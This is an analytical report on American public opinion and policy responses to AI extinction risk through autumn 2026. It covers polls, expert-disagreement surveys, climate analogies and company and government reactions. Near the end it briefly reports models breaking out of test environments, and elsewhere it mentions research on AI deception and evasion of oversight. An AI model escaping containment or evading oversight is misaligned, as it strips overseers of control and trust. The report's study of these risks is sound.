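| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The gap between the parties seems to have opened around the winter of 2025–26, but the survey questions differ too much to be sure. The October 2025 figures combine people who thought AI somewhat risky with people who thought it very risky, which could hide a difference in how strongly the two parties felt. Republicans had been the more concerned party in Pew's surveys from 2021 until 2025.

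Commenters in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion of an earlier YouGov survey on extinction, thought the survey's wording probably biased the answers. But if YouGov used the same wording in 2023 and 2026, that bias cannot easily explain why only liberals' answers changed.

### Whether party cues caused it

In political science, party cues are signals from politicians that show voters what people like them are supposed to think. The most obvious candidate, President Trump calling the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, came too late to explain much of YouGov's comparison, which was published by the next day and so must have relied mostly or entirely on earlier polling. Conservatives' concern had not fallen since 2023, so if Republican leaders influenced them, they did it by preventing a rise like the one among liberals.

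The Trump administration had made faster AI development a priority, and some liberals probably came to distrust the technology because Trump favoured it. But partisan cues about AI were still weak in March 2026. In an NBC News poll reported by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans handled AI better, 19% thought Democrats did, and 33% said neither party was good at it. Officials in both parties were promoting AI at the time.

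Republican voters don't always follow their leaders on AI either. The Trump administration wanted a federal law that would override state rules on AI, but three surveys by the Institute for Family Studies in 2025 found overwhelming opposition to such a law in both parties (*The Artificial Politics of AI*, 2026). The institute also opposes such a law, so its choice of questions may have increased the opposition it found.

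Trust is a possible explanation that doesn't depend on cues from politicians. The Wisconsin survey found that supporters of the two parties saw similar risks in AI but differed in how much they trusted scientists. Academic scientists have given many of the best-known warnings, so if Democrats trust them more, those warnings would alarm Democrats more, whatever politicians said. Both explanations could be true, but these polls can't separate them because each poll used different respondents and none varied what respondents heard. Researchers would need to follow the same voters over several years, or randomly assign voters to see statements about AI from politicians of each party.

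### What polarisation did to climate warnings

Opinion on climate change split in a similar way. In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats did, but only about two fifths of Republicans. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied the news coverage of those years and concluded that Republican voters were largely reacting against Democratic politicians who had taken up the issue. Liberals who come to worry about AI because Trump dismisses the danger would likewise be reacting against a politician from the other party.

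Polarisation was only one cause of the weak American response to climate change. In July 1997, when voters of the two parties still agreed about the science, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Polarisation made later policies easy to reverse. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again when Trump returned. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 without any Republican votes, and a Republican Congress cut many of them back in 2025.

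The same could happen with AI even as the public becomes more worried. If liberals and conservatives are weighted equally, the share of them concerned about extinction has risen from about 44% to 53% since 2023. But precautions against loss of control must last as long as companies are building dangerous systems. A safety rule that lapses whenever the other party wins would give much less protection than one might expect from the polls.

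People warning about AI can try to avoid this by choosing messengers whom both sides trust. *When people see me, they know me; they trust what I say*, a study of wildfire smoke in Washington State, stresses that people are more likely to change their minds or behaviour when they already trust the person informing them. For conservatives worried about AI, that person might be a general or a pastor instead of a professor. But the messengers in the smoke study didn't have to persuade people that smoke exists, and a trusted local messenger who knows little about AI would still have to decide which experts to believe.

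## Whether disagreement among experts lowers concern

Experts disagree a great deal about AI, and there are two opposed predictions about how this affects a warning. One is that people and officials treat a dispute as a reason to wait, because nobody wants to pay for precautions against a danger that many specialists doubt. In the 1988 paper that introduced SARF, Kasperson and colleagues instead expected public disputes to increase concern about hazards that people already fear. People may conclude from the experts' disagreement that nobody understands the danger.

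Both predictions could be right about different people. A dispute might frighten a voter who already dreads AI and reassure a minister who would rather not act. To test the predictions, researchers could randomly assign people to hear that experts agree or disagree about a danger, then measure their worry and their support for costly measures. They would need to do this for both a feared hazard and one that worries hardly anyone. If disputes give people a reason to wait, people told that experts disagree should support less action on both hazards than people told that experts agree. If the 1988 paper is right, they should be more worried than the other group about the feared hazard.

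### Climate change and manufactured doubt

Climate change provides the most evidence, because scientists agree about its cause and much of the public thinks they don't. Between 97% and 99.9% of the peer-reviewed research finds that human activity is changing the climate. But people in six European countries put the level of agreement much lower, from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland, according to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024).

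Opponents of climate policy worked to sustain this belief that scientists disagreed. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty" a main issue, and warned that voters' views would change if they thought the science was settled. Like the tobacco companies before them, these strategists evidently expected doubt to reduce the demand for action.

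People who spread misinformation may have overestimated what they could achieve. Dan Kahan, who studies science communication at Yale, argues that researchers who look only at bitter public disputes will always find misinformation and wrongly conclude that it caused the disputes. In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, he gives the example of genetically modified (GM) food. Campaigners spent $25 million on referendums to require labels, and lost in three liberal American states. After 20 years of campaigning, fewer than half of Americans knew that GM food was on sale, and attitudes barely differed between left and right.

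The GM food example is weaker than it looks. In polls, most Americans do not say that GM food is safe, although most scientists think it is, so the campaigners may have created some concern without getting people to act on it. Kahan shows that misinformation is not enough to start a lasting political conflict. It could still help sustain a conflict that politicians have already joined, as they had with climate change by the time Luntz wrote the memo.

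### Telling people that scientists agree

If people worry less because they wrongly believe experts disagree, correcting that belief should make them worry more and want more done. The 27-country study tested this on 10,527 people recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned about a third to read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third also read that 88% of scientists agree it is a crisis, a figure from a survey of scientists who wrote the UN's climate reports. A control group read neither.

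The table gives the effects of the 97% message in standard deviations, which allow comparisons between different scales. The last column converts each effect into the percentage of the control group that the average reader of the message would rank above, assuming that the answers follow a bell curve. With no effect, this would be 50%.

| Outcome | Effect | Share of the control group below the average reader |
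|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People learned the fact, but their other views changed little. The effect on worry was so small that its margin of error included zero, and the evidence leaned slightly against any effect on support for action. Adding the 88% figure didn't help. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, found much the same, with an effect of 0.56 on estimates of agreement and about 0.1 on people's own beliefs and worry. Some American studies have found an increase in support for action, but one of the meta-analyses, which also covered other kinds of message, found none.

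The participants had less to learn than most people, since they already put the agreement at about 85% on average before reading anything, and 68% had a university degree. The message improved estimates most among people whose initial estimates were lowest, including those on the right and those who distrusted climate scientists. A single sentence in an online survey is also a weak treatment compared with years of news coverage.

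Given these limitations, the results slightly support the prediction that disputes reduce concern, since people who learned that there was less dispute worried a little more, if their worry changed at all. The results don't support the idea that proving a consensus leads to action, so researchers who warn about AI shouldn't expect governments to act as soon as experts agree.

### Scientists who mute their own warnings

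Scientists can also weaken a warning before any opponent hears it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures were in the upper part of the projected range. But in its first report, in 1990, the IPCC had predicted more warming than occurred, so the bias has not been constant.

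Scientists have also seen colleagues publicly criticized for giving warnings. In January 1992, NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine above the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The rest of the winter was unusually warm, which prevented the icy clouds that the chemical reactions need, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of creating a panic for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. The warning had been credible because the chemistry was sound, and a severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011.

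Writing in a group may strengthen this caution. When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, satellite data and fieldwork had recently shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC could not model these changes, so it assumed the ice flow would stay roughly constant and projected, with a caveat, a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the reports.

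Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* explains how this can happen without anyone hiding anything. Many scientists worry that officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it to justify doing nothing, so they publish only what they can all accept. If most of them think a number is between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be 100, the range they can all accept is "1 to 10", which omits the higher estimate even though nobody has refuted it.

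On the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt calls the evidence for this bias "weak tea". He thinks the ice-sheet case shows that scientists prefer dangers they can put numbers on, and points out that some researchers readily make dramatic predictions, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. A colleague replied in the comments that such people are exceptions, because scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule and public attacks. Both explanations lead to much the same problem for someone trying to prepare for the danger, because a preference for numbers also mutes a warning when nobody can model the worst outcome, as with loss of control of AI.

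More recent evidence points the other way. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from six IPCC reports and ten American and British news outlets. The summaries for policymakers emphasised the more severe end of the findings in the longer technical summaries, and newspapers went further, though both stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepted. Pielke, a critic of the panel, reports in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the summaries shifted by 4% to 13% of the largest possible amount, and that the press added another 5% to 9%.

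These findings are compatible with those of Brysse and colleagues, because Brysse and colleagues compared predictions with what later happened, while Galiani and colleagues compared each summary with its source. A technical report could understate a danger, and its summary could then make the danger sound more dramatic by quoting the top of a range that was too low. In SARF's terms, one station attenuated the signal and the next two amplified it.

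AI researchers seem less reticent than climate scientists, at least in public. The *International AI Safety Report* also avoided the "1 to 10" problem by describing the whole range of opinion on loss of control instead of only the part that everyone accepted. Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against outcomes, but AI researchers' forecasts of technical progress have mostly been too low, as the sea-level projections were.

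### How far AI experts disagree

People who warn about AI can't honestly tell the public, as climate campaigners could, that the dispute among experts is largely an illusion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 who were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high figures.

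The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part in AI Impacts' survey, and he refused. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions assume the viewpoint of people who expect disaster. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers answered four differently worded questions about such outcomes, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This shows that the exact wording mattered little, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four questions raised the possibility of extinction. About one in seven of those invited responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for participation bias in the journal version of the paper, but nobody knows what the others would have said.

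Researchers seem less concerned about extinction when they choose the subject themselves. In a survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% said existential risk worried them most. This is compatible with the first result, because the first survey measured how likely researchers thought the danger was and the second measured its priority. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

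*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might be unable to control. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Their unfamiliarity might explain why they worry less, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about safety.

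Campaigners sometimes claim more agreement than this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to halt the race to build such systems, asserts a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. The other 62% gave a lower chance. Most experts seem to agree that the danger deserves attention, but they have no consensus on how likely it is, and a campaign that claims one is easy to rebut.

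Agreement is also weaker evidence when those who agree did not form their views independently. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. The median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the human answers. But the models learned from much of the same text, possibly including reports of the survey itself, so their combined answers may be little better as evidence than a single opinion.

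### Probability, timing, mechanism and remedy

Experts who seem to disagree about how likely catastrophe is may be answering different questions. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Someone could accept Williams's figure and still expect humanity to survive, because governments might step in.

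Disagreement about timing is just as wide. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's median. As in the older survey that Yudkowsky discussed, the answer depended on the question. When asked about the full automation of occupations, researchers gave a date about 69 years after 2047.

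*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 panel in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Events can therefore settle some disputes about timing long before the experts expected.

Disputes about mechanism concern how a catastrophe would happen and what might prevent it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, mapped these disputes using 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They used language models to break down guests' statements about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then paired arguments from opposite sides and looked for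 contradictions between their premises. They were most interested in "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

As a baseline, they assumed that each kind of premise would cause disagreement in proportion to how often people used it.

| Kind of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
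| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests argued mostly about causes and the future, and much less about values or present facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block hostile systems much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a system that rewrites itself to a perpetual motion machine, and stresses that extinction would leave no second chance.

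The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of AI experts, and people may argue in public from premises that don't drive their opinions. Language models also did most of the interpretation, although two people who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196 of them. Koçak and colleagues point out that a separate project, in which experts from both sides spent months working through their differences, also traced the dispute to different beliefs about causes and forecasts. If that is right, new evidence could narrow the dispute, which would be unlikely if the two sides wanted different things. Koçak and colleagues worry that the dispute may harden into one about identity before the evidence arrives.

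Some academics doubt that the mechanisms pessimists describe deserve this much attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including papers that assumed machines would become conscious. Their criticism of those papers is fair, but the search ended in September 2024 and covered two academic databases, so it probably missed much of the experimental work on deception and evasion of oversight, which AI researchers often publish elsewhere. The review also shows that the doubts come from scholars with their own arguments, so investors who oppose regulation did not have to invent the dispute, though they may take advantage of it.

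People who share a fear can still disagree about what to do. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec contacted early signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Of the 37 who responded, almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small, but it shows why a long list of signatures is poor evidence that experts agree on a policy.

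These disputes have different implications for a government that is deciding whether to wait.

| Experts disagree about | Example | What a government could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Median of 5% and mean of 16.2% in the same survey | Prepare, unless it has good reason to believe only the very lowest estimates |
| Timing | A gap of about 69 years between two wordings | Start first on precautions that take longest to put in place |
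| Mechanism | Whether safety measures can keep pace with AI | Fund tests of the rival explanations, and prefer precautions that would help under several of them |
| Remedy | Signatories who did not want or expect a pause | Compare remedies, and begin with those that are cheap and reversible |

A headline saying that experts are divided about AI could refer to any of the four disputes. An official who thinks the experts disagree about whether there is any danger might delay a cheap precaution that both sides would support.

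### How the AI dispute affects the public

No published experiment seems to have compared the reactions of people told that experts agree about AI risk with those of people told that experts disagree. The closest is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University but did not vary how much agreement people heard about. The audience was also unusually worried before the event, putting the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average.

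Polls offer only indirect evidence. Experts have argued about AI in public since at least 2023, yet most Americans still worry that it threatens human survival. The 1988 paper would predict this for a feared hazard, but concern might have been even higher if the experts had agreed. Concern may also have risen because of AI's rapid progress, or because people distrust AI companies.

The climate results may not apply to AI either. The 27-country study cites evidence that even a little perceived dissent can undermine a message about consensus, and suggests that 88% agreement may not have been high enough to persuade people. No honest statement about the probability of extinction from AI could claim nearly that much agreement. In Field's sample, 78% of experts think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and someone could easily test whether a message saying so makes people more worried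 or draws their attention to the other 22%.

### A panel split between 1% and 20%

Disagreement among experts is not evidence of safety, whatever it does to public opinion. Suppose a minister asks ten equally qualified experts for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and five say 1% and five say 20%. The minister's adviser reports that the experts disagree, and the minister decides to wait until they agree.

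If the minister has no reason to trust one group more than the other, the simplest estimate is the average:

(5 × 1% + 5 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 10.5%

The average is 10.5%, the same as if all ten experts had given that figure, in which case nobody would have told the minister that the danger was unproven. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme answers. Here it is about 4.5%, still more than four times the lower group's estimate.

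Suppose the minister has good reason to favour the optimists and gives the pessimists only a one in ten chance of being right. The estimate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, nearly three times the optimists' figure. No expert on the panel gave an estimate of zero. To get down to even 1%, the minister would have to be certain that the pessimists were wrong, and a split panel is a poor basis for that certainty.

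The split does make research more worth funding. If all ten experts had said 10.5% on the basis of the same solid evidence, more research might not change what the minister should do. With a split panel, a study that showed which group was right could either save the cost of an unnecessary precaution or justify a much stronger one. Waiting makes sense only if somebody is doing that research and is likely to have an answer before the danger arrives.

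## Whether concern about AI has turned into priorities and law

Autumn 2026 is the closest thing yet to a test of whether warnings about AI lead to action. In less than a week, a researcher resigned in protest from a leading AI company, a senior colleague publicly agreed, and the heads of four rival companies said that development should slow down. Congressional elections were approaching, which gave politicians a strong reason to notice what worried voters. The test was imperfect because the United States was at war with Iran and fuel prices were rising fast, which would have made it hard for any new issue to get attention.

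### Warnings from inside the companies

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Their reasons were that the tools did not exist and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

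Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In the same exchange, Hubinger estimated that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

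According to the 1988 paper on social amplification, resignations on grounds of conscience should alarm people. In this case, someone responsible for managing the danger also confirmed what the person resigning had said. According to SmarterArticles' essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon then told the BBC that colleagues were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at buying rural property.

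On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the release of increasingly powerful systems (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their endorsements differed in how much they promised. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the first of Anthropic's commitments. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct", which commits Google to very little.

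In a post of 8 October called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, urged safety-minded employees to quit. A wave of resignations would be more convincing than another statement because employees would be giving up very well-paid jobs. But it would leave the companies with fewer people who object to dangerous decisions.

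### The response in Washington

The most drastic proposal in Congress came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause work on the most advanced systems, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. SmarterArticles dates the bill's announcement to 3 September and its formal launch to 23 September. Coxon resigned five days after the announcement, so Coxon's warning brought the bill publicity but did not cause it.

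President Trump's tone changed more than once. On 11 September he told reporters that the risk of extinction did not concern him, but that losing the race to develop AI would be very bad for the country. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen, and the next day he called those fears a "hoax". At the end of the month, however, he held a summit with representatives of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

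On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

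In two months, the president went from denying the danger to accepting that some of it was real. This change in concern produced one modest action, a task force. It gives named officials responsibility for the problem, which is more than a speech does, but does not by itself oblige any company to do anything. The November statement ruled out most of the measures that would impose such obligations.

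A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most respondents thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations (summarised in Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). In a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

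### How worried Americans are

Three polls asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity or threaten its survival, each in a different way.

| Poll | Date | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for POLITICO | 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
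| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The percentages rise across the polls, but the questions also become easier to agree with. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could still call it a moderate risk, and someone who thinks it very unlikely could still be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. SmarterArticles concludes from the POLITICO figures that the September warnings increased people's fear. The warnings may have had that effect, but it cannot be established by comparing polls that used different questions.

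In September, Quinnipiac University found that 53% of people thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. This suggests that the warnings changed less than the headlines implied, but the question was only about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

The stronger answers better indicate how many people are seriously worried. In the POLITICO poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would someday destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, a total of 37%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned. The figures are almost the same despite the different wording, so perhaps three or four Americans in ten take the danger very seriously, and roughly as many again are mildly worried.

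Many of them worry more about people misusing AI than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Still, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important task for the government. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which Mousicos describes, 61% thought people would have little or no control over AI that was smarter than humans at nearly everything.

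People don't expect the companies to solve the problem either. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Yet Landymore reports that in the POLITICO poll, about half thought the leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, and only 26% called the warnings a marketing stunt.

### AI among voters' priorities

In a second AP-NORC poll, conducted on 8–12 October, the same public put other problems first when asked which issues mattered most to its vote and what the next Congress should focus on. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026).

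| Issue | Among the most important to their vote | Should be a high priority for Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 84% | About 80% |
| Iran war | 64% | About 70% |
| AI | 35% | About 40% (new laws to regulate it) |

People could name as many issues as they liked, so even these figures exaggerate how many would put AI first. The 35% must also include people who are worried about their jobs, their children or their electricity bills. But as many people named new AI laws as named investigating the Trump administration, which candidates had talked about all year, and reducing the budget deficit was only about ten points ahead.

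The 35% figure is far below the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but close to the 38% who were very concerned. The two polls surveyed different people, and nobody knows how far the groups overlap. But the figures fit the explanation that seriously worried people give AI some priority and mildly worried people don't. If so, much of the apparent gap between concern and priority comes from counting "somewhat concerned" people as alarmed.

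Gallup's results were similar. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that half of registered voters called each of the first two extremely important, and EconoTimes gives 47% for the Iran war. The item closest to AI was the construction of data centres, at 30%, which is a respectable score for a subject that few voters had heard of two years earlier. However, someone could care a great deal about a local data centre without caring at all about an AI system escaping human control.

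SmarterArticles also cites a Gallup survey from March that asked people to rate a list of 16 national problems. AI was not on the list, which SmarterArticles takes to mean that few people volunteered it as a worry. But Gallup chose the list, so AI's absence doesn't show how people would have rated it.

Senior congressional aides seem to have expected voters to care little about AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey done in the spring, they chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Aides who expect little voter interest in AI have little reason to spend their employer's time on an AI bill. They could choose only three issues and answered months before Coxon resigned, so the results don't prove that they underestimated voters' concern about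 AI.

### Protests, laws and company promises

Very few people have protested about loss of control. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the two groups that organised the march, called it the largest protest yet specifically about AI safety. SmarterArticles uses the turnout as its most exact measure of the gap between belief and behaviour, but the march took place more than six months before the September warnings, so it cannot show how people responded to them. A photograph from the relevant period, in Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), shows what the caption calls a "small group" with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

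Voters did more, but mostly about data centres, which they rejected in nearly every local ballot in November. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of voters disliked it when elected officials supported data centres in their area, while 8% liked it. Politicians can therefore lose votes by supporting data centres, but there is no comparable evidence that they lose votes by ignoring the risk of extinction from AI.

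In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, so Mousicos's statement on 30 October that no federal laws on AI had passed is slightly too sweeping. The law passed with almost no opposition, and it addresses a harm with identifiable victims, many of them teenagers, rather than loss of control.

The states have gone further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, explicitly including a model that evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. These laws count against the claim that governments will do nothing until there is a disaster, but not very heavily, because they mainly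 require companies to disclose what they are doing. The highest fine for a violation in California is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Both laws came before the events of September, so they are better evidence of the slow effect of earlier warnings.

The companies' record is mixed. Before the September warnings, Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). During the summer, after their models broke out of test environments, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, which was a real but probably small sacrifice.

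The promise to slow down is harder to judge. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that agreeing was easier than carrying out the agreement, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) notes that other forces were still pushing for faster development. A month after Amodei's essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been a year or more earlier. Most of the work behind those improvements began before the essay, so the estimate does not prove that Anthropic broke its word, but there was no sign of a slowdown. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had already warned in July that companies were under intense pressure not to slow down by themselves.

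### Why worried people do so little

The best-supported explanation is that people had more pressing worries. Khatib reports that petrol prices rose 9.1% in September and that energy cost 20.4% more than a year before. Someone who can't afford to fill the car can rank AI lower without doubting that it is dangerous. If this is the main reason, AI should move up the rankings once the war ends and prices settle, even without new warnings.

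People may also feel that nothing they do will matter. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His remark doesn't show how common the feeling is, but other answers in the same AP-NORC poll suggest a reason for it. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of those who identified with a party thought it was better at handling the issue. Voters who want stricter control of AI therefore have no obvious party to vote for, and a party that expects no votes from the issue has little reason to offer a policy on it.

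People cannot do much as consumers either, because closing a ChatGPT account does not make the next model any safer. By contrast, when scientists warned in the 1970s that the gas in aerosol sprays was damaging the ozone layer, many Americans switched to roll-on deodorant, and each of them reduced the problem a little at almost no cost.

Most of the people who fear AI probably also use it. In YouGov's October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, although 53% of all respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply worried about what it does to children. People can consistently use a product and want the government to regulate it, as most drivers do with cars, though SmarterArticles finds it strange that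 people can hold such beliefs and open a chatbot within the hour. To show that daily use weakens the demand for action, a survey would have to compare equally worried users and non-users and find that the users were less willing to support costly rules. The polls cited here don't make that comparison, so daily use is the explanation with the least evidence behind it.

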